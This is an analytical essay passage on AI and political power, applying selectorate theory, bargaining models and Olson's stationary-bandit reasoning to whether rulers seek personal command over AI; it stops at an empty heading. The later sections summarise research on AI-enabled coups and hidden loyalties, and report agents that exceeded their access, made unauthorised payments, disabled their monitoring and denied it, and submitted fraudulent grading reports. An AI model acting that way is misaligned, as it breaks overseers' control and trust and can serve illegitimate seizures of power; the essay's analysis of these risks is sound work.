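Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's prediction for large coalitions depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions don't justify. Using simpler models built on the same assumptions, they find that leaders of more inclusive regimes won't necessarily rely on public goods to stay in office, though they may be more likely to provide club goods. They don't want to abandon the theory, and the size of the winning coalition still matters in their revised version.

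Club goods would make dominance more attractive to a large coalition. Suppose the winner of the contest could also supply an AI tutor open only to supporters' families, at the same cost of $1,000 a unit as public goods, and supporters valued it in the same way. In the first comparison, the break-even probability would fall from 71% to 50% for the million-person coalition, but only from 21% to 20% for the 100-person coalition. A democratic leader with a loyal party could then have a fairly strong reason to compete for dominance, even though no supporter would receive a noticeable amount of cash.

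A related difficulty is that one person in a coalition of a million has almost no effect on who wins and would receive the public goods even without voting for the leader who provides them. It therefore isn't obvious how public goods attract anyone's support. *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011) offers a solution in which parties reward groups of voters according to how strongly each group supports them. For example, a party might promise a new data centre to whichever province gives it the most votes. One more vote is very unlikely to change the government but could help the province get the data centre, so people may even vote for a party whose policies they dislike.

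*Group Incentives and Rational Voting* (2011) adds that a party can get a similar effect by threatening to punish the least supportive group. *Motivating political support with group-based rewards* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2019) compares such promises with tournaments in which groups compete for a prize. None of this defends the original prediction against Arena and Nicoletti's critique. The first two works came before the critique, and rewards for a favoured province are closer to club goods than to benefits for everyone, so if anything they support it.

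The criticism weakens the theory's predictions about small coalitions less. A leader with a hundred supporters can afford to make each of them rich, whatever leaders with millions of supporters do.

### Bargaining between two ruling groups

In the examples so far, the guaranteed share is a fixed offer. In practice, countries would negotiate over it, and each side would have some idea of what the other side's decision-makers wanted. Krainin and Ramsay (2018), in *Dyadic Conflict*, model such a negotiation between two countries, Home and Foreign, which divide a public good that benefits everyone and a private good that only their elites share. Each member of an elite of m people values a settlement with x public goods and y private goods at x + y/m, while an ordinary citizen values it at x.

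Krainin and Ramsay illustrate the distinction with the desert between Kuwait and what is now Saudi Arabia. A 1922 agreement made part of it a neutral zone, which attracted little interest until the discovery of oil nearby in 1938. The two states later divided the territory and agreed separately on oil exploration. Elites took most of the oil income, while the settled boundary gave the wider populations security and clearer legal rights.

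In the model, Foreign makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether Home is strong or weak. Home accepts a generous offer either way but accepts a low one only if it is weak, so a low offer leads to war if Home is strong. How private goods affect the risk of war depends on who makes the decision in Home.

Suppose elites make the decisions in both countries, and Home would win a war with a probability of 60% if strong and 30% if weak. Suppose also that the amount in dispute grows by $1 billion of private goods. With a generous offer, Foreign keeps $400 million of the extra money. With a low offer, Foreign keeps $700 million if Home accepts, and if Home refuses, Foreign's 40% chance of winning the war is worth $400 million on average. The extra money can therefore only make the low offer more tempting, which increases the potential for conflict.

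If Home's median voter decides instead, the same money makes peace more attractive. The voter gets no private goods and doesn't demand any, so Foreign's elite can keep the whole $1 billion in a peaceful settlement but would risk losing it in a war. If ordinary voters decide in both countries, the amount of private goods makes no difference.

For AI, this suggests that company profits and board seats would be most dangerous in a negotiation between two governments that both depend on small elites. It also complicates Drexler's hope that uncertainty would make great powers cautious. In Krainin and Ramsay's basic model, war happens only because Foreign doesn't know how strong Home is. A government that is unsure of winning may prefer to share, but it may still try offering very little if it doesn't know how little its rival will accept.

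Widening the ruling group can increase the potential for conflict. This happens when Home's elite is no larger than Foreign's, the range in which the result for two elites holds, because Home demands more private goods when more people have to share them. Once Home's elite is sufficiently larger than Foreign's, adding private goods reduces the potential for conflict, because Foreign would rather concede public goods and keep the private ones.

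Krainin and Ramsay also respond to the objection that private goods are fungible, since a government can sell oil and spend the proceeds on schools. They argue that decision-makers care only whether the settlement is better for them than war, and have no reason to turn private gains into public ones after agreeing to it. This seems right, but it doesn't address a ruler who wants to turn public money into private gains. That conversion made coalition size irrelevant when the ruler could spend the share freely.

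Their model implies, awkwardly for a guaranteed national share, that the cheapest way to win over a small elite is to pay it directly. If Home's elite has 10,000 members and Foreign's has 20,000, a transfer of private goods worth 1 to each member of Home's elite takes only a half from each member of Foreign's. The result is more extreme in the square-root example, where the contest at even odds is worth 5,500 to each member of the 100-person coalition. A share that paid only for public goods would have to be worth about $30 billion to match that. But the original $5.5 billion share would be enough if it came with about $10 million for each member, or $1 billion in total.

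Krainin and Ramsay similarly find that the effect of a tax depends on which gains it covers. When Home's elite is small enough that Foreign prefers to offer it private goods, a tax that redistributes some of those goods to ordinary citizens makes the elite bargain harder and increases the potential for conflict. Taxing only the spoils of war reduces that potential, which is lowest when the elite keeps its private gains from an agreement but loses any from a victory.

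Ordinary citizens may get very little from such an arrangement. If Home's elite is smaller than Foreign's and there are enough private goods to satisfy it, Foreign's best offer contains no public goods.

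## The view that personal command over AI is the main prize

A ruler who depends on a hundred people has to keep paying them, and has to pay them more as the country gets richer. On the personal-command view, the main thing such a ruler could gain from AI is no longer needing them. Money from a guaranteed share of AI wealth might buy the generals' support for another year, but a ruler who commanded AI systems that do the generals' work might not need that support at all.

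Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out in detail how this could happen. It is mainly about preventing coups, including in established democracies, but it starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, all of whom can refuse.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. So many parts of society were dissatisfied that the officers could not make the country function well by force. Davidson thinks very capable AI would change this by letting a government replace the people who refused to cooperate.

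### Doing without other people

Forethought describes three developments that could let a few people rule without much help.

One is AI that openly obeys a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on whether an order is legal. Some officials resign in protest, and AI systems take over their work. This might be legal. Davidson suggests current American law might allow military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

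An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, few employees would be able to notice, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next.

The last is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development. This could matter even if the army and civil service used little AI. A head of state with sole access to such a system would have a large advantage over parliament, the courts and rivals in the ruling party.

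For a ruler who already depends on few people, open obedience is probably the most valuable of these, since there may be no court or newspaper able to insist on AI that puts the law first. Hidden loyalty looks more like a threat to such a ruler, because it could easily benefit a company executive or an ambitious general instead.

Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the areas that matter for holding power, and that can control robots as well as do office work. Nobody can test the argument against past cases, because no past ruler has had such a workforce. But its starting point, that supporters have power because the ruler needs them, is well supported and is also the starting point of selectorate theory. If that is right, anything that replaces supporters takes their power away.

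### Why command stays scarce

Personal command over AI is easier to withhold than income. A ruler can hide money, but it is useful mainly when spent, and it then goes to contractors, soldiers and shopkeepers, who can spend it on something else. But the ruler can use AI every day and remain the only person who commands it.

Personal command is also rival, unlike the AI model itself. A brigade of robots can't obey two people who give it opposite orders. If the ruler gives the defence minister a veto, the minister gains exactly the control that the ruler loses. So personal command is a private good in the full sense, even when the software behind it costs almost nothing to copy.

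Abundance need not make command less attractive, because a thousandfold expansion could give every country a thousand times as many machines, but each country would still have only one highest command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that AI could give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, but warns that the same progress could concentrate almost all power in one country, one company or even one person. Its reasoning, which is close to Forethought's, is that supporters can now desert a dictator who disappoints them, while loyal automated forces could not.

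Abundance might even make command more valuable. In the example from selectorate theory, a ruler with a budget of $11 billion and a coalition of 100 had to spend about 30% of it, or $3.3 billion, to keep the coalition loyal. If the budget grew a thousandfold, their loyalty would cost $3.3 trillion. A ruler who no longer needed the coalition would save that money.

A ruler who wants power mainly to live comfortably and die of natural causes might get most of this from shared abundance, without any command over AI. Bostrom and colleagues' view that most people get rapidly diminishing utility from power would apply to some rulers. Personal command over AI is most plausibly the main prize for rulers who want power for its own sake or fear what would happen to them if they lost it.

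A ruler could gain some of this command without AI dominance. The ruler's country could buy AI systems from the leading country, or receive them as part of a guaranteed share, and use them to replace its police. But the supplier could cut off access or build in restrictions, so the ruler would depend on the supplier instead of the police. Dominance would remove that dependence and could also extend the ruler's power abroad. Forethought warns that whoever seized power in the leading country might end up controlling the rest of the world.

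### A coalition that expects to shrink

Supporters have less reason to want this prize. The small-coalition view assumed that a victorious ruler would share the winnings with those who had supported the contest, because the ruler would still need them. If victory brings AI that can do their jobs, the ruler can drop most of them. Forethought makes the same point about people who help carry out a coup, since the new ruler could afterwards replace even their closest allies with AI.

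In the square-root example, public goods again cost $1,000 a unit, the guaranteed share provides $5.5 billion of public goods, and victory brings $11 billion. The share is worth 2,345 to each person. A member with a safe place in a coalition of 100 values victory at 11,000, and so prefers the contest if the chance of winning is above 21%.

If victory lets the ruler cut the coalition to ten, those ten would want 99% of the prize as private goods, which gives each of them about $1.09 billion. The country gets only about 109,000 units of public goods, worth 330 to each person. Victory is therefore worth about 33,330 to a member who stays and 330 to one who is cut.

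If nobody knows which ten will stay, each of the hundred has a one-in-ten chance, and victory is worth

0.1 × 33,330 + 0.9 × 330 = 3,630.

The break-even probability is 2,345 divided by 3,630, or about 65%. Members who are sure to stay need only a 7% chance of winning.

| Member's position after victory | Value of victory | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe place in a coalition of 100 | 11,000 | 21% |
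| Coalition cut to ten, sure to stay | 33,330 | 7% |
| Coalition cut to ten, even chance of staying | 16,830 | 14% |
| Coalition cut to ten, one-in-ten chance of staying | 3,630 | 65% |
| Coalition cut to ten, sure to go | 330 | None: prefers the share even to certain victory |

A member with a one-in-ten chance of staying is nearly as cautious as someone in a coalition of a million, who needed a 71% chance. The calculation assumes that dropped members lose only their income. If the ruler jailed or killed them, so that they lost the public goods too, the break-even probability would rise from 65% to 70%.

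The ruler and most of the coalition may therefore want different things. If the chance of winning is 50%, the contest is worth 1,815 to each of the hundred, which is less than the share. A challenger who promised to accept the share would offer them more, and that promise would not depend on who ended up in the new coalition. The ruler could lose office for entering the contest, even though the same hundred people would have welcomed it if their places had been safe.

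Much depends on how the members rate their own chances. If each thinks they have an even chance of being among the ten who can stay, they will all support the contest at odds of one in seven. People who have risen to the top of a dictatorship may well overrate their chances, and a ruler could encourage this by privately assuring far more than ten people that they are indispensable.

The example assumes that the ruler passes the whole prize on to the coalition. But if the selectorate numbers 1,000 and the next round counts half as much as this one, the ruler could keep a coalition of ten loyal by spending about 26% of the budget. Members with a one-in-ten chance of staying in the coalition would then prefer the share even to certain victory, while those sure to stay would need a 14% chance of winning to give up the share.

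The smaller coalition saves the ruler little money because a challenger who needs only ten people can promise each of them a fortune, and the ruler has to compete with that promise. The ruler would keep about $8.2 billion, compared with $7.7 billion when the coalition had 100 members. So the people who remain in the coalition benefit most from its shrinking. The ruler would benefit much more if AI provided guards whom no challenger could bribe, a possibility the example leaves out.

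### What insecurity costs the ruler

Supporters may realise that they are about to become unnecessary while the ruler still needs them. Zeilberger (2024) studies a closely related problem in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*. The original selectorate model assumes that the current ruler's supporters are sure of their places, but Zeilberger points out that many dictators have purged their inner circles. In Ethiopia in the 1970s, nearly all the chief founders of the ruling council, the Derg, fell victim to its internal struggles. Other inner circles have been remarkably stable, such as the Chinese Communist Party's leadership under Hu Jintao.

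Zeilberger compares the original model with the opposite extreme, in which supporters are equally unsure of their places under either leader. The ruler then has to match the challenger's best offer in full. In an example with a coalition of 300 and a selectorate of 10,000, the ruler keeps a surplus if the supporters are secure and nothing if they are not.

In the $11 billion example, a ruler with 100 secure supporters pays each of them about $30 million and keeps $7.7 billion. If the supporters become as unsure of this ruler as of any other, the ruler has to pay each of them $100 million and keeps nothing.

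AI that can replace supporters might produce this kind of uncertainty, because whoever took over the AI systems could also do without those supporters. A colonel would then have no special reason to prefer the current ruler to the next one. So a ruler who is visibly building an automated army may have to pay human soldiers more until it is ready, which is a reason to build it secretly or quickly.

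Zeilberger uses the model to explain why members of an inner circle sometimes allow purges. Insecurity forces the ruler to pay more, and those who survive collect the higher payments. Some members could therefore gain by making the whole group less secure. They might also gain from a cut from 100 members to ten, where the survivors' income rises more than tenfold. If ten members are confident enough of keeping their own places, they may help the ruler push out the other ninety.

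The evidence for the model is mixed. It predicts that insecure coalitions receive more private goods, which fits the corruption of many regimes that carried out purges. It also predicts more public goods, including civil liberties, and Zeilberger acknowledges that this looks wrong for Stalin's Soviet Union and Idi Amin's Uganda. Terror may have left those rulers with no credible challenger to compete with. If so, the supporters of a sufficiently brutal ruler might not be able to demand anything. Zeilberger also finds that the effect fades as the coalition grows, so it should matter much less in a democracy.

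Nothing would enforce a ruler's promise to keep all supporters after victory once the ruler no longer needed them. Giving them part of the command would be more convincing. If the AI-controlled forces acted only with the approval of several senior officers, the ruler would still need those officers. This would lower the officers' break-even probability from 65% towards 21%, so sharing command could make the ruling circle more willing to gamble on dominance.

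### People whom the ruler would still need

An obvious objection is that AI systems also need people, such as engineers to train them, technicians to maintain the data centres, and officers to decide where to send the drones. Forethought accepts that this matters at present. It says that secretly making a prominent AI system loyal to one person would currently be very hard and take a lot of technical work.

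But the need for engineers may be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how far AI had automated AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold doesn't mean AI can replace the engineers, but it does make them a less dependable check on a ruler than they were a few years ago.

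The disagreement can arise even if the ruler still needs some people. In the example, it appeared when the coalition fell from 100 to ten. A country might employ thousands of engineers, but a ruler who could easily replace any of them would not need any particular engineer's support.

If only a few people can alter the systems the army runs on, though, those people become essential supporters. AI might therefore change who is in the coalition before it makes the coalition smaller. A general who hopes to benefit from dominance could lose their place to an engineer as well as to a machine.

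Officers may be able to stop a ruler from seizing more power, but the ruler may not need them afterwards. Davidson argues that a leader may need only a minority of the armed forces in a crisis if the rest stay passive, and that this would also apply to automated forces. Governing for decades takes more than military support, as the Ghanaian officers discovered. Until AI can do most of the work in an economy, a ruler with an obedient army would still need farmers, doctors and power-station staff to work. These workers have some bargaining power, but it is spread over millions of people who find it hard to act together.

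### Shared access and AI that refuses

Forethought is fairly optimistic that institutions can prevent anyone from gaining personal command over AI. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could pass through the ordinary hierarchy of officers, or require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a court able to veto them. For less dangerous capabilities, such as strategic advice, Forethought favours wide access, so that opposition parties and auditors have tools as good as the president's.

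These measures would directly reduce the value of the prize. If parliament and the courts each had to approve important uses of the country's AI systems, a ruler who won the contest would have to share command with them. That is very different from sharing command among loyal officers, because parliament and the courts might want the ruler removed.

A determined leader could abolish such arrangements. Forethought replies that some of them are hard for a leader to remove alone, because other powerful people benefit from them or they are part of contracts with suppliers. It also thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. Until it is clear who will control the most capable systems, even powerful people have reason to want protection from whoever does.

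This last argument is similar to the case for a guaranteed share, which also works as insurance. It should appeal to a general or a company executive who could end up on the wrong side of a coup. It is less persuasive to a sitting head of state, who already has the best claim to command the AI systems. Forethought says that its analysis of these measures is specific to democracies, although many of the principles apply more widely. Parliaments and courts are least able to restrain the rulers who depend on the fewest people.

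Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegally. Companies already train models to refuse some harmful requests, and this protection could still work in countries with weak courts. Forethought wants models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone give other models secret loyalties.

Requiring AI to follow the law offers much less protection where the ruler writes the law. Forethought expects difficult cases even in a democracy. During a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about which orders are legal, and a leader could use AI advice to prepare a plausible justification. Someone could also divide a plan into tasks that each look like ordinary lobbying or police work. A ruler who controlled the developer might demand a version of the model that never refuses.

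Even imperfect refusals could still reduce the value of commanding AI. A ruler who gives a human general an illegal order risks refusal. If an AI system might also refuse, or report the order, the ruler gains little by replacing the general with it.

### Whether anyone can own command over unreliable AI

Personal command is worth having only if the AI systems obey. In 2026, OpenAI began to publish cases in which its systems had not obeyed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

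These weren't isolated accidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified all of those organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, and it is misaligned if it does things that its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted.)

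The hospital data and wallet cases might not alarm a ruler much. In both, the model went too far in trying to finish its task, and some rulers would happily accept that from an AI doing the work of secret police. Other cases are more worrying for anyone who hopes to rule through AI. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed an incident in September in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". A month later, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of them then denied it. In another case, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. A ruler who relied on AI to watch the army would need to know that its reports were true.

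Better testing might not settle the matter soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on behavioural tests because training has taught them to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations. This is a problem for rulers, because the situation that matters most to them is a real attempt to remove them from power, which is hard to simulate convincingly.

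In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They thought the claim was probably correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

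Personal command over AI is also a risky prize, because models strong enough to replace an army and a civil service are probably strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody would yet have established that they obey orders.

If losing control of AI is as bad as losing the contest, with a value of zero, the break-even probability of winning is the original one divided by the chance that the systems obey. If that chance is 50%, members who are sure to stay need a 14% chance of winning instead of 7%, so they would still enter the contest at quite poor odds. Members with a one-in-ten chance of staying would prefer the guaranteed share even to certain victory. They would do so whenever the risk of losing control is above about 35%, while the secure members would do so only above 93%.

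Losing control could easily be worse than losing the contest, since AI that escaped human control might kill everyone. If losing control were as bad for the secure members as victory was good, a risk of about 46% would deter them. But a ruler who otherwise faced prison or execution might accept an even higher risk.

The decision depends on how reliable the ruler believes the systems are. Public disclosures should make rulers more cautious. But if OpenAI needed months to discover what its own agents had done, a ruler could wrongly believe for quite a while that command was secure. Forethought notes that people are unlikely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned AI, but might attempt one with systems that only appeared obedient. Such a coup could succeed until the AI systems took power themselves.

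Unreliable AI also keeps people necessary. A ruler who doubts the machines will want engineers to check them and soldiers who can act if they fail, so the ruling coalition can't shrink as far. Better methods for making AI obey would remove this restraint and increase the value of personal command, unless those methods also made the systems refuse to serve one person against everyone else.

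## The view that rulers gain more from broad growth

On the broad-growth view, a ruler who still needs people to run the economy could want them to have a secure share of AI wealth purely out of greed, because the ruler takes a cut of any national income that share adds.

Olson came to this idea through a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who stays does better by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile and by paying for things that make them richer. Olson calls this stake in a country's output an encompassing interest. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) turned the idea into a mathematical model.

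### What a fixed cut gives a ruler

Suppose a ruler takes a fixed fraction t of national income Y and spends G on productive public goods, such as ports and power lines. The ruler keeps

tY − G.

Another dollar of G costs the ruler a dollar and brings in t times whatever it adds to national income. So the ruler keeps spending until the last dollar adds only 1/t dollars to national income. That is $2 for a ruler who takes 50% and $10 for one who takes 10%. The ruler who takes 10% would turn down a power line that cost $1 million and added $9 million to national income, because only $900,000 of that would reach the treasury.

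For an illustration, suppose that national income in billions of dollars is 200 + 20√G, and that taxes don't affect how hard people work.

| Ruler's cut | Last dollar spent adds | Spending on public goods | National income | Ruler's surplus | Left to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1 billion | $220 billion | $21 billion | $198 billion |
| 50% | $2 | $25 billion | $300 billion | $125 billion | $150 billion |

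The ruler with the larger cut invests 25 times as much and runs a much richer country, but leaves everyone else with less. Even in the model that gives rulers the best reasons to want growth, a ruler who wants it won't necessarily share it.

In the full model, people work less when taxes rise, so the ruler doesn't take everything. Groups that earn money in the market have another reason to hold back. Olson gives the example of a majority that earns three-fifths of national income and takes another fifth through taxes. It stops when taking another dollar would cost the country $1.25. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to continue until the damage is at least a hundred times what it gains. A general whose fortune comes from one AI company's profits has incentives much closer to the lobby's than to the majority's.

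A ruler who takes a fixed share of national income has almost the same incentive to accept an AI agreement as the country does. In the thousandfold expansion, the country needed a 92% chance of winning to prefer a contest, while the intelligence chief whose income only doubled under the agreement needed 15%. The ruler would also need 92%, whatever the size of the share, because a fixed share grows a thousandfold when national income does. But if a ruler who normally took a tenth of national income could take only a hundredth under the agreement, the break-even probability would fall to 61%.

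This also eases the trade-off between protecting a share and making it attractive to a small coalition. In the earlier example, a share that paid only for public goods gave the ruler nothing to pass on to supporters. But if $5.5 billion spent on ports and power lines raised national income by $11 billion, a ruler who took half would collect $5.5 billion, as much as if the share had been paid in cash. If the ruler could spend that money on 100 supporters, and could invest the winnings of a contest equally well, the coalition's break-even probability would rise from 21% to 71%. Better care for pensioners would not have this effect, however much they valued it, because it would add little to taxable income.

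### Rulers who may not last

All this assumes that the ruler will stay in power long enough to benefit. Olson observes that a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. Suppose a data centre is worth $10 billion and yields $1 billion a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler gains more by taxing it than by seizing it only if they expect to stay in power for more than ten years.

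An autocrat can promise never to seize investors' assets, but no court can enforce the promise, so investors may build fewer data centres even under a patient autocrat. Olson concludes that autocracies will rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

Insecurity also discourages public investment. If a ruler who takes 50% has an even chance of being in office when the returns arrive, the ruler's expected share is 25%, so the ruler stops investing once another dollar would return less than $4, instead of $2. With the same odds, a ruler who takes 10% stops at $20. In the illustration above, the first ruler's spending would fall from $25 billion to about $6 billion.

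*Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015) explicitly assumes that the ruler stays in power indefinitely and spends nothing to do so. Selectorate theory starts from the cost of keeping power, but the two can be combined. In the earlier example, a ruler with 100 loyal supporters kept 70% of the budget. If that ruler also kept 70% of new revenue and took half of national income, he would keep 35 cents of each extra dollar of income. He would stop investing when another dollar of public investment added less than about $2.86 to national income, instead of $2. Paying supporters therefore weakens the ruler's interest in growth without coming close to removing it, while expecting a coup weakens it much more.

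Personal command over AI could let a ruler plan further ahead, because someone whom nobody can remove can wait decades for the returns from broad growth. This is an uncomfortable argument for broad growth, because the same security would leave the population with almost no way to demand a share of the gains.

### Gains that innovators cannot keep

The record of past innovation suggests that a ruler may gain less from owning the companies that develop AI than from taxing everyone who uses it. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) concluded that firms had captured only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from their technological advances.

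In a 2004 version of his study of American businesses outside farming, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. He used equations he had derived from the idea that if firms kept the gains from a cheaper way of making something, their costs would fall while their prices stayed up, so fast productivity growth would appear as higher profits. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gains at first, and assumed that about a fifth of this disappeared each year as competitors caught up.

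Suppose AI adds $1 trillion to a country's welfare and the firms that develop it keep 2% of that. A ruler who seized those firms would get $20 billion, while a ruler who left them alone and taxed the other $980 billion at 10% would get $98 billion. This is a good case for taxing growth rather than seizing firms, although some of the $980 billion would never appear as taxable income. For example, people may value a free AI tutor highly without earning more because of it.

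But $20 billion split among 100 supporters is still $200 million each, and a ruler can take the companies and tax everyone else as well.

The 2% figure may not carry over to AI, because it depends on how much of the benefit a developer keeps at first and how quickly rivals erode that share. If a benefit lasts forever and is discounted at 10% a year, an innovator that keeps 7% at first and loses a fifth of its share each year gets about 2% of the total value. A developer that kept half at first would get about 6% if it lost three-quarters of its share each year, and about 17% if it lost a fifth. A ruler can raise the developer's share by licensing a single supplier and keeping out competitors, but this slows growth.

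Nordhaus also measured profits from innovation, which differ from the income of people who own machines. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing resources in the long run. That could happen even if every developer gave its AI models away, since people would still need chips and electricity to run them.

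### Open models a few months behind

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best current evidence that a lead in AI is hard to keep. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap again in December and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

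Recent open models are also useful and cheap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, whereas nobody, in their view, used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

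But customers have paid much more for models that are a few months ahead. MIT Sloan describes a five-month study of OpenRouter, a service that lets users switch easily between models. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and open ones cost 23 cents, yet closed models took nearly 96% of the revenue. Open models' price advantage may also be shrinking. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an October analysis by the software company Village, found that an open model was the best buy at only 3% of price points, down from 41% in June.

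The developer may therefore keep its rents even if rivals quickly match each model. A company that always releases a better model before rivals match the last one can stay four months ahead for years. Nordhaus's figure would then be a poor guide to its profits.

The gap is also wider in some areas that matter for power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a government that kept its best system secret could be further ahead than they show.

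If open models do spread most of the gains, a winner has less to take. Suppose that after a thousandfold expansion the winner of a contest got 55% of the total and the loser got 45%. A side would need only about a 53% chance of winning to break even against an equal split, because losing would leave it only slightly worse off. But the gain from winning would also be small. If the contest destroyed just a tenth of the total, the winner would have less than an equal split would have provided, so fighting would not be worthwhile even if victory were certain.

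This applies to income, but four months could be decisive in a war, and the spread of models can aid repression as well as prosperity. Semafor notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails. A ruler who wanted AI for the secret police could therefore download a fairly good model and strip out its refusals, without winning any contest for AI dominance.

### Growth without workers

The main objection to the broad-growth view is that AI could let a ruler profit from growth without needing the population. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue have little financial reason to educate people or build them roads, and many such countries have stayed poor. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to treat people similarly once AI can do their jobs more cheaply.

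Under McGuire and Olson's rule, this could happen without any change in the ruler's character. Suppose that today another dollar spent on schools adds $3 to national income, and another dollar spent on data centres adds $1.50. A ruler who takes 50% of national income funds the schools. If AI then replaces most workers, the dollar spent on schools might add 50 cents and the dollar spent on data centres $4. The same ruler would then build data centres and neglect the schools. Drago and Laine make this point about teachers. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but that doesn't give anyone in power a reason to pay for them.

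The intelligence curse is therefore compatible with the claim that rulers want growth, but it removes the main reason to think that growth would reach other people. Olson's stationary bandit leaves subjects some of their income because they would otherwise stop working. Higher taxes don't make computers work less. They might lead private investors to build fewer computers, but a government that owned the data centres wouldn't need private investors. Its share would be 100%, so by the 1/t rule it would invest until the last dollar added exactly one dollar of output. That is the ideal amount of investment for the country as a whole, but the ruler would own everything it produced.

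Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and because people still have to manage the wells, the ministries and the army. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia's gets about 75%. If AI companies came to provide shares like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, the curse would be taking hold.

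In Restrepo's model, a ruler might depend very little on workers, because human work is worth only the cost of the computing needed to replace it. If computers could do 999 times as much as the whole workforce, wages would be at most 0.1% of national income. A ruler who taxed all income at 50% would then lose no more than about 0.05% of national income if everybody went on strike.

The same model gives much less reason to worry about living standards. Drago and Laine fear that most people could become unable to earn even a subsistence wage. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before advanced AI, because people could always go on producing for one another as they do now. This result requires competitive markets, and it can fail if people have to bid against AI companies for land or energy. Many people could also lose even if total wages don't fall. Still, a ruler's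 lack of interest in workers doesn't by itself make them destitute, though it does leave them much more exposed to a ruler who decides to take their land.

Rulers of countries that use AI but don't produce it may have the opposite problem, since the taxable profits could end up abroad. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue and that multinational companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. They propose a tax on tokens, collected where people use a model instead of where its computers are. At a 10% rate, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the customer's government.

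A token tax would give such a ruler a share of AI-driven growth, and so a reason to prefer cheap AI access over a risky bid for dominance. It would do little to restore the ruler's interest in schools. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have some incentive to look after their citizens.

### Why rulers might still share

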